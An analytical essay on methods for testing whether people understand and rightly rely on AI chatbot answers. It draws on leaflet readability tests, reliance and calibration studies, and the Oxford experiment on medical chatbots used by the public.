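The three tasks come from leaflet testing. *User test*, a presentation by Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's Medical Products Agency, lists them as "find, understand, act." EU law requires companies to consult patients about the leaflets of medicines authorized since October 30, 2005. A 2009 European Commission guideline, available on the website of Kosovo's medicines agency (AKPPM, 2025), describes one way to do this. Croatia's medicines agency still refers companies to the guideline in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (HALMED, 2026).

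An interviewer first tries out the questions on three to six people, then tests the leaflet on ten. If the results are unsatisfactory, the interviewer revises the leaflet and tests it on new people until a group of ten gives satisfactory results. Ten more people then read the final version. Each interview lasts up to 45 minutes and usually covers 12 to 15 questions. The questions follow a different order from the leaflet and use different words, so that nobody can answer by matching phrases. The company writes down the expected answers beforehand. It excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and tries to include people who find written information difficult.

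To pass, the leaflet must enable 90% of participants to find each piece of information, and 90% of those must show that they understand it. This works out to 81% of all participants, or 16 out of 20. The leaflet has to pass on every question separately, so good results on easy questions cannot make up for a bad result on the dose.

A score of 16 out of 20 is a rough estimate of how well the public would do, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. If only 70% of all readers understood a sentence, it would still have a 24% chance of passing. If 90% of readers could answer each of 15 questions about a leaflet, the leaflet would still fail on at least one question about half the time, assuming the results were independent. The pass mark also counts all failures equally, although four people who would take a double dose matter more than four who said "don't know."

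The guideline treats the test mainly as a way to find faults. The Norwegian medicines agency (DMP) does the same in *Readability testing and bridging*, which says that the consultation indicates which sections of the leaflet need work but does not itself improve them. Tong (2021), in *Developing and user testing new pharmacy label formats*, used the method this way for the labels of four fictitious medicines. Forty people tested the first labels, partly by planning a dosing schedule from them, and another 20 tested the revised ones. The developers of the invented chatbot could do the same with its most common replies, but a chatbot words its replies differently each time, so a pass for one reply does not apply to the next.

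### Misreadings that nobody expected

Multiple-choice questions can only detect misunderstandings that their author thought of. In an interview, a participant might say they think "24 hours" starts again at midnight, so that someone who took eight tablets in the evening could take two more at one in the morning. The researchers could then reword the reply and add a question about midnight to the larger test.

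Interviewers can also ask people to think aloud, saying what they are reading, expecting and doubting as they go. In the first part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants submitted the wrong answer in nine of them. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources.

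In the recordings, several people treated a detailed explanation as a reason to believe the answer. Contradictions made them suspicious, as when ChatGPT stated that Paris had hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo and also that each had hosted two. People rarely asked for sources until the researchers showed them examples of how to do so. Scores alone would have included the nine wrong answers but not these reasons.

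A sample of sixteen people is too small to show how common any of this is, and half of them had technical knowledge of language models. Talking through a task may also make people read more carefully than they would at home. Small samples can still reveal common problems. If one reader in ten has a particular misunderstanding, 20 interviews have an 88% chance of including at least one such person, but the chance falls to 18% if only one reader in 100 has it.

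### Surveys in advertising disputes

An advertisement can mislead people without containing a false statement. When one US company sues another over a message that an advertisement only implies, it normally needs evidence of how consumers understand the advertisement, usually a survey.

The surveyor shows the advertisement to likely buyers and first asks an open question, such as what it tells them about the product. The surveyor then asks narrower questions that include "don't know" as an option. A control group sees the same advertisement without the disputed claim, because some people will report a message whether or not it is there.

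Suppose the company behind the invented chatbot advertises that it "checks every answer against the official label." In a survey, 34% of people who see the advertisement say that a pharmacist reviews the replies, compared with 12% of a control group who see it without those words. Subtracting the control figure leaves a net 22% attributable to the claim. US courts have no fixed threshold, but they have often accepted net figures of 15% or 20% as evidence that an advertisement misleads. Courts may give a survey little weight if it sampled the wrong people, used leading questions or lacked a control group.

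A study of AI answers needs to test both whether readers understand the right message, as leaflet tests do, and whether they take away a wrong one, as advertising surveys do. A reply that 80% of readers understand may leave most of the others with the same dangerous belief. Neither kind of study shows what people will do, because a person can understand that an advertisement promises a pharmacist's review without believing it.

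### How many people a comparison needs

Twenty interviews are far too few to show that one wording is better than another. Suppose the researchers expect 70% of readers to understand the current reply and 80% to understand the new one. They want an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power), using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people they need in each group is roughly:

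*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20] / (0.80 − 0.70)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. Telling 70% from 75% would take about 1,250 per group.

Subgroups need their own sample-size calculation. If a fifth of the 290 people in each group have low literacy, that is only 58 people per group, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more among them. A company that wants to claim that the new wording helps people with low literacy has to recruit more of them.

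Real improvements in comprehension can be small. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemini simplified 31 difficult texts. The 4,563 participants were randomly assigned to see the original, the simplified text or both, and to answer questions with or without the text in view. When people could see the text, simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. Detecting that difference would have taken about 2,560 people per group if each had answered a single question, but most participants answered between eight and 14.

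The gain was larger than average for biomedical articles, at 14.6 points. Even with the simplified texts, people got more than half of the questions wrong, though they were paid survey takers with no particular reason to care about topics such as lung disease. In pilot studies, long texts had turned the task into a search for information, and many typed answers had been too short to show whether people understood. The researchers therefore used short texts and multiple-choice questions, which made scoring easy but kept them from discovering unexpected misreadings.

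### How sure people are that an answer is right

A reader can understand an AI answer and still not realize that it is wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge whether an AI's answer is correct. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

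The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users do not normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true."

They used two measures. For the first, calibration error, they sorted answers into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Suppose people are 90% sure of 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% sure of another 100, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 12.5 points. The second measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing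 gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. People's calibration error was much larger than the models', and they generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. So the models' confidence contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but readers did not get it from the explanations.

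The other 179 people read explanations that varied in certainty ("I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure," "I am sure") and in length. Both affected people's confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a statement of certainty.

Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In this subset, people's calibration and AUC improved. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A warning that an answer is doubtful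 may help more when people can look the answer up or ask someone.

The models are old, and users may not be overconfident about the answers of newer ones. Only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, because the researchers deliberately included many questions about which the models were unsure. If a current model gets 95% right, the same high ratings from users could be about correct on average. Those users might still be unable to tell which 5% are wrong, so the weak AUC is probably the more lasting result.

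Matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence works only if that confidence is also accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that their confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. An app that accurately reported this confidence would therefore tend to overstate how likely its answers are to be correct.

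### How certainty wording changes reliance

A participant who only has to say whether an answer is probably right loses nothing if it is wrong. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a game that gave participants points for relying on a right answer, took points away for relying on a wrong one, and gave none for looking the answer up. Participants saw only an opening such as "I'm certain it's...", so they had little besides the wording to go on. Wang and Hu later gave the game to models.

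The AI's wording strongly affected how often people relied on it. On mathematics questions, people relied on the AI 90.1% of the time when it sounded certain, 58.5% when it sounded moderately certain and 14.6% when it sounded unsure. Reliance was somewhat lower for law, but the differences between subjects are uncertain. The researchers published only the overall rates, and Wang and Hu estimate that eight of the 30 differences between pairs of subjects stand out clearly from chance. All eight compare mathematics or algebra with philosophy, religion or law.

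The same words can also have different effects depending on what else the AI has written. People relied on moderately certain phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from an AI that usually sounded unsure than from one that usually sounded certain. (The paper's text and table give different rates but the same gap.) A test of single replies would miss this. In the same study, 74% of participants were willing to work again with the AI that usually sounded certain, compared with 39.8% for the one that usually sounded unsure. A company that chose its wording by popularity would make its AI sound certain, whether or not that certainty was justified.

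*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier experiment with a similar game, found that people rely heavily on AI answers even when the answers include no wording about certainty.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a newer version of the test in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and compared their choices in that language with their choices in English. When the AI sounded certain, people relied on it 66.3% of the time in English and 78.9% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but people gave the hedges less weight than they did in English.

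The researchers estimated the chance that a certain-sounding answer from GPT-4o is wrong and a person relies on it. They multiplied each reliance rate by the share of these answers that were wrong, which was 11.3% in English and 14.9% in Japanese, and got 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, but they are a good reason to test a chatbot's wording in every language it supports. Under the leaflet guideline, a test in one language followed by a careful translation is normally enough, but even a faithful translation of "I think" may affect Japanese readers differently.

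### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Rel-A.I. measures how much people rely on an AI, but less reliance is not always better. Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. To measure it, researchers need to show people a known mixture of right and wrong answers.

Suppose users of the invented chatbot judge 100 right replies and 100 wrong ones:

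| | Right replies | Wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept | 90 | 70 |
| Users reject | 10 | 30 |

Users accept 90 of the 100 correct replies, so the company could truthfully announce that they accept 90% of correct replies. But they also accept 70 of the 100 wrong ones, which means 44% of the 160 replies they accept are wrong. Overall, they judge 120 of the 200 replies correctly, or 60%, compared with the 50% they would have scored by accepting everything.

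The result changes if the chatbot is usually right. With 950 right replies and 50 wrong ones, the same users would accept 855 of the right ones and reject 15 of the wrong ones. They would judge 87% of the replies correctly, compared with 95% if they accepted everything. They would reject 95 right replies to avoid 15 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if accepting a wrong reply is more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for questions about an overdose but not for questions about television listings.

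Researchers should report acceptance rates for correct and wrong replies separately. If a blanket warning lowered acceptance of correct replies from 90% to 70% and of wrong replies from 70% to 50%, users would accept fewer wrong replies without getting any better at recognizing them. A warning that lowered only the acceptance of wrong replies would be a real improvement.

In the second part of their study, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prewritten replies attributed to a fictitious AI. Half the replies were wrong. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, even though a reader could notice a flaw in the reasoning. Adding links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted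 itself, but this result is based on only three explanations, which happened to contain contradictions when the researchers generated them.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a newer kind of explanation, the reasoning trace, which is the text that some models generate before they answer. High school graduates judged answers by DeepSeek R1 to university entrance problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates below follow from the accuracy figures in the paper:

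| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People judged 60.4% of answers correctly whether they saw the full trace or arguments for and against the answer. In both groups, they accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones. These figures support a weaker conclusion than that of Palod and colleagues, who say that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and that traces merely persuaded them. The groups differed in which mistakes they made, with people accepting 55% of wrong answers after seeing the full trace and 47% after seeing the two-sided arguments. But each group had only 25 people,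 and therefore about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could easily explain that difference. The two-sided format is promising for a product where accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, but it needs a test with several hundred people.

### Why ratings of understanding and trust are weak substitutes

Asking people whether they understood an answer, or whether they trust the AI, is much easier than testing them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people gave higher ratings for both understanding and trust when a language model had added a written explanation to a chart of how an AI reached its decision. Those ratings show that people liked the explanations, but fluent but wrong explanations would have raised the ratings too.

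When researchers have collected both ratings and test results, the two often diverge. In the simplification study, people's confidence rose significantly in more subject areas than their scores did, and Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud sessions, participants who agreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT rated their confidence at 6.15 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.97 for those who agreed with a right one. The 6.15 average comes from only nine answers, but there is no evidence here that people felt less sure when they were wrong.

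Trust ratings predict behavior to some extent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in an AI and how often they followed its recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." A company trying to raise trust scores might discourage the checking that protects users. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people coped best with an AI's wrong predictions under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

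Because of such problems, some researchers observe whether people rely on AI answers instead of asking whether they trust them. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) takes this approach, noting that rating scales are prone to bias and that people can misread the items. But more reliance is an improvement only if the AI was right, so this measure also needs both right and wrong AI answers.

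Ratings are more useful when researchers combine them with test scores. Suppose a new wording of the invented chatbot's reply raises comprehension from 70% to 75%, but also raises the share of readers who are both wrong and very sure of their answer from 8% to 15%. The average score improves, but nearly twice as many people would take the wrong number of tablets without asking a pharmacist.

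## Testing what people decide with AI help

Someone can understand an AI answer and still ignore it, or fail to get a useful answer because of how they phrased the question. A decision experiment captures both problems. Researchers give people a situation, a tool and a choice to make, then score the choice. They usually describe the situation in writing, because it would be unethical to have someone with real chest pain rely on a chatbot that might be wrong.

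One such experiment allows an unusually direct comparison with automated tests. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the same three language models on exam questions, on written cases the models handled alone, with simulated patients and with members of the public.

### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Each scenario also describes the patient's lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did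 not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Their combined lists became the answer key for conditions.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined that they were the patient, then said which service they needed and which medical conditions they considered relevant to that decision. Most people completed two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

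### Where the right condition was lost

The researchers first gave each model the full text of each scenario 60 times and asked it the same questions. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of their replies on average, with rates from 90.8% for Command R+ to 99.2% for Llama 3.

When participants described the problem instead, the models mentioned a relevant condition less often, in 65.7% of conversations for GPT-4o, 67.0% for Llama 3 and 73.2% for Command R+. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' own final answers in each chatbot group included a relevant condition. The control group's rate was 47%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, and the difference from each chatbot group was statistically significant.

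| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% in each group | Below 44.2% in each group |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | About 43% |

The second loss was larger than the first. Participants named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one to them. If a better chatbot asked enough questions to mention a relevant condition in 94.9% of conversations, and users still named one only half as often, about 47% of users would name one, which is about the same as in the control group. This calculation is rough because some participants may have named conditions they already knew about, but it suggests that better questions from the chatbot would not be enough.

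The scoring rule affects the size of the second loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key, and wrong conditions carried no penalty. A participant who listed every condition the chatbot suggested would therefore have scored as well as the chatbot. But participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, while the chatbots suggested 2.21 per conversation. Some people may have named only the condition they found most convincing, although the question asked for all of them.

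However, the participants' selections were not much better than random picks from the chatbots' suggestions. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0% were in the answer key, compared with 38.7% of those the participants listed.

### Choosing what to do

Going to the right place for care matters more to a patient than naming the condition, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right place. Across all four groups, 43.0% of responses matched the doctors' choice, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

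The models were also much weaker on this question. Working alone, they averaged 56.3% in choosing the best course of action, ranging from 48.8% for Llama 3 to 64.7% for GPT-4o. Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people using it, so its poor advice was a large part of the problem, and a clearer conversation could have improved their decisions only a little.

Any of the chatbots could have improved or worsened people's choices by a few percentage points without producing a statistically significant difference. With 600 responses per group and about 43% correct, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly 5.6 percentage points. The actual margin is somewhat wider, because most participants gave two responses and one person's answers may resemble each other.

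Bean and colleagues state on their project's web page that "people are better off not using chatbots." Their experiment supports this for naming medical conditions, but for choosing what to do, it supports only the weaker claim that these chatbots gave no detectable advantage over people's usual sources.

Participants who had used GPT-4o chose no better than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

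### What went wrong in the conversations

To find out why so much was lost, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out some of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 36% to 70%.

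One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, left out where the pain was and how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. In another scenario, in which the patient had bleeding around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and the other to rest in a dark room.

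The second participant omitted the most important detail, but a doctor would probably have asked how the headache began. Bean and colleagues ask in their paper why humans fail when they interact with these tools, but a doctor writing in BMJ Future Health (2026) questions whether it was the human who failed. Sorting relevant symptoms from irrelevant ones is a large part of a medical consultation, and patients do not normally have to do it alone. Bean similarly told the New York Times that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

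The models clearly made some of the mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia." In another case, one chatbot recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, although the participants were in the UK.

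People also used the chatbots in very different ways. Several asked mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could offer. One held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Another noticed that the chatbot had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion. An average score would have hidden these differences, some of which a designer could act on.

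### How badly the automated tests predicted the results

To test the models on exam questions, the researchers selected 236 multiple-choice questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the passing mark for a human candidate. Across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30, and higher than their score for choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

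The exam scores were not only too high but also largely uncorrelated with people's results, so a developer could not have used them to predict which topics would give users trouble. Noise may be part of the reason. Only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned bleeding around the brain, so one lucky guess could raise the score on either topic by 10 points or more. More questions of the same kind would reduce the noise, but they would still give the model a complete description of the patient, which users may not provide.

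The simulated patients should have come closer, because they had to hold a conversation. GPT-4o played the patient, with instructions to use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no new symptoms. It held ten conversations per scenario with each model, 300 in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so the simulation reproduced some of the loss between the scenario and the final answer for naming conditions, but none for choosing a course of action.

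The researchers then tested whether people did better on the scenarios where simulated patients did better. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that people scored 10 points higher, on average, on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the simulated scores did not help predict people's scores.

| Model | Coefficient for course of action | Coefficient for relevant conditions |
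|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation had no detectable predictive value for conditions and a little for the course of action, though only GPT-4o's interval clearly excludes zero. The simulated patients were almost perfectly uniform, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. GPT-4o's coefficient of 0.33 therefore means roughly that people scored 33 percentage points higher on the scenarios where simulated patients always succeeded than on those where they always failed. A coefficient of 1 would have been possible only if people had been equally uniform. The simulation therefore ranked scenarios somewhat better than the coefficient suggests, but its results would have been a badly misleading estimate of the share of people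 who would choose correctly.

The customer service studies also found that simulated users succeeded too often. The Oxford comparison shows that a test can include a conversation and still miss most of what goes wrong when a person takes part.

### Objections to the experiment

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the comparison between models alone and models with users was "somewhat misleading", because people with expertise had probably written the queries for the models. Doctors did write the text, and it presented every relevant symptom in an orderly form, which a real patient's account would not. But the participants read the same text, and it avoided specialized terms, so the comparison fairly measures how much information was lost between the text and the participant's answer. It does not show how accurate a model would be for a patient who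 had to notice the symptoms first, and the 94.9% should therefore not be used in advertising.

The objection also does not affect the comparison with the control group. Both groups started from the same page, and the finding that chatbot users did no better than the control group does not depend on how well the models did alone.

The written scenarios are a more serious limitation. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. This could bias the results in either direction. Someone in pain knows where it hurts without checking a page and has a strong reason to read the reply carefully, but fear might make the same person read less carefully or play down a symptom. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their participants felt none of the urgency of a real emergency, and they recommend more realistic tests once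 chatbots succeed with scenarios.

Google has taken a step in that direction. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. No conversation met the researchers' preset safety criteria for stopping it, but the physicians stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. By the earlier calculation, with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether using the chatbot left patients better off.

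The models in the Oxford experiment are now old. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had withdrawn the version of ChatGPT's model used in the study. It also said its newer models made far fewer of the common mistakes and were roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions could reduce the first of the two losses, but internal tests of a model's replies cannot show whether users have become any better at choosing among the suggestions.

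Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that, in tests without lay users, newer models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor would consider before the evidence is complete. The models still did best when they had full information, which patients seldom have at the start.

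*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that an exam format can also make models look worse. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently patients needed care. Their accuracy was 63.6% in the multiple-choice exam format and 70.1% when they received messages written in a patient's style and could answer freely. The study did not test what people would decide after reading the answers.

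The researchers also tested the models through their APIs, in a chat window they had built, so the same participants might have gotten different results from the same models in the public apps.

### When advice did improve people's decisions

Software may still be able to help people decide where to seek care, despite the Oxford result. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with Ada, a symptom checker that asks a structured series of questions. The 600 participants in Germany each read one of 27 descriptions that patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. They chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, saw advice from one of the two tools, and chose again.

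The share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but hardly changed with ChatGPT's, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. Every participant answered twice, so some might have improved just by thinking again. That is unlikely to explain Ada's result, because the ChatGPT group also answered twice and did not improve.

Participants saw a finished page of advice and did not talk to either tool. The researchers had pasted the patient's whole description into ChatGPT, and the lead author and two assistants had entered the symptoms into Ada. This design removes the first problem found in the Oxford experiment, incomplete questions, but ChatGPT's advice still did not help. Ada's 11-point gain may be smaller in ordinary use, where patients have to answer its questions themselves.

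The researchers also watched 24 people use the tools and interviewed them. Some criticized replies as generic, and some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. People tended to use the tools to gather and analyze information but made the final decision themselves. A list of possibilities leaves most of that decision to the reader, which may be one reason the Oxford participants made so little use of the chatbots' suggestions.

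A good result for one symptom checker does not carry over to others. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about where to seek care. Symptom checkers' accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%, compared with 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for people without medical training. Kopka and colleagues had chosen Ada because it was among the best in earlier tests.

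### A strong result with no patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to diagnose difficult cases. It does much of what critics of the Oxford chatbots wanted, including asking for missing information and revising its diagnosis as answers arrive.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working on such cases scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

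The information in these cases came from a language model called the Gatekeeper. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains that the Gatekeeper has access to the patient's case and reveals information from it. When MAI-DxO asks how a headache began, it gets an answer from the file, whereas a patient might misunderstand the question, have forgotten, or answer a different one. The test therefore measures whether the system asks the right questions, which the Oxford experiment showed to be important, but it replaces the patient with a far more reliable source.

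No patient had to understand the diagnosis or act on it, either. The physicians were compared with MAI-DxO and did not use its advice. Microsoft's results are strong evidence that the system can reach a correct diagnosis under good conditions, but the Oxford experiment suggests that much of such a lead can disappear when ordinary people are involved. In that experiment, GPT-4o also named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when tested without users.

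Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. That would test whether the system gets the information it needs from real people. To find out whether patients make better decisions, the hospital would also have to record what they chose to do and compare their choices with those of patients who did not use the system.

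### Designing a similar experiment

The company behind the invented chatbot could test the paracetamol answer in this way by asking participants to imagine they have a headache and have already taken some cold capsules. The participants would receive the packets, use the chatbot as they like, and count out the tablets they would take.

The company first has to choose what to compare the chatbot with. Comparing it with people who get no help would make it look good, but few of its customers have no other help. The Oxford control group, which used its usual sources, gives a better idea of what changes when someone switches to a chatbot. AI summaries in search results were still uncommon when the Oxford researchers collected their data, though, so a similar control group today would often be reading AI answers as well. The choice of comparison can matter a great deal. MAI-DxO's lead over physicians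 was 47 points when the physicians had reference works and 61 points when they did not.

Payment affects how hard people try. Each Oxford participant received £2.25 whatever they answered, so a careless answer did not reduce their pay. Kopka and colleagues paid €0.53 and added €0.06 for a correct final decision, which gave people a small reason to try. The company could randomly assign participants different bonuses. If people with a larger bonus did much better with the chatbot, low effort would explain part of any failure, and the result would be weaker evidence about patients who have a real reason to concentrate.

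A single accuracy score may hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose 60% of people count out the right number of tablets whether they use a chatbot or the printed leaflet. With the chatbot, 10% take too few and 30% take too many, while with the leaflet, 30% take too few and 10% take too many. The two would have the same accuracy score, but three times as many people would overdose with the chatbot. The Oxford researchers reported overestimates and underestimates of urgency separately for this reason. They also checked their scoring software against 200 answers they had scored by hand, because participants misspelled the names of conditions.

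To measure appropriate reliance as well, the company would have to include some wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions with an AI whose answers or citations were sometimes wrong. The invitation did not disclose this. The physicians' accuracy improved overall, but they also made errors by following the AI. Anyone who runs such a test with the public should tell participants afterwards which answers were wrong, so that nobody leaves believing a dangerous dose is safe.

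The number of scenarios needs as much thought as the number of people. The Oxford experiment had 600 responses per group but only ten scenarios, all about common conditions, and a different ten might have given a different average. Recruiting another thousand people would not reduce that uncertainty. For the invented chatbot, testing thirty combinations of medicines with 20 people each would reveal more about the product than testing one combination with 600.

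Finally, the company should preregister the study, which means publishing the planned comparisons and scoring rules before collecting data. Otherwise it could try several outcomes and announce the one that favored the chatbot. Bean and colleagues preregistered the human experiment, but later added tests of the models without human participants, using exam questions and simulated patients, to help explain their results. Those added comparisons deserve a little less confidence than the one between the chatbots and the control group. A preregistered plan can still change for good reasons. A technical fault stopped two of the models from replying, so the researchers had to replace 98 participants and change their rule for when to stop recruiting, and they reported both changes. They also reported that 101 people dropped out after the experiment began, in similar numbers from each group. If people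 who found the chatbot confusing had left more often than others, the chatbot would have looked better than it was.

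## Measuring effects on users over time

A decision experiment usually ends within an hour, when the participant makes a choice. Companies also make claims about slower changes, for example that an AI tutor improves children's mathematics or that a coding assistant saves its users time. To test such a claim, researchers have to follow people for weeks or months and compare them with similar people who did not have the product.

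### Choosing an outcome and a comparison

Suppose the company behind the invented chatbot wants to claim that it makes painkillers safer to use. The company needs an outcome it can measure in both users and non-users, which rules out anything recorded only in the app. It could ask everyone to keep a diary of the tablets and cold remedies they take, then count how many people exceed the daily maximum of paracetamol at least once in a month. It should also record untreated pain, because a chatbot that frightened people away from painkillers altogether would prevent overdoses too.

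The choice of outcome can reverse a study's result. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. If researchers had measured only the practice problems, they would have reported that both versions helped.

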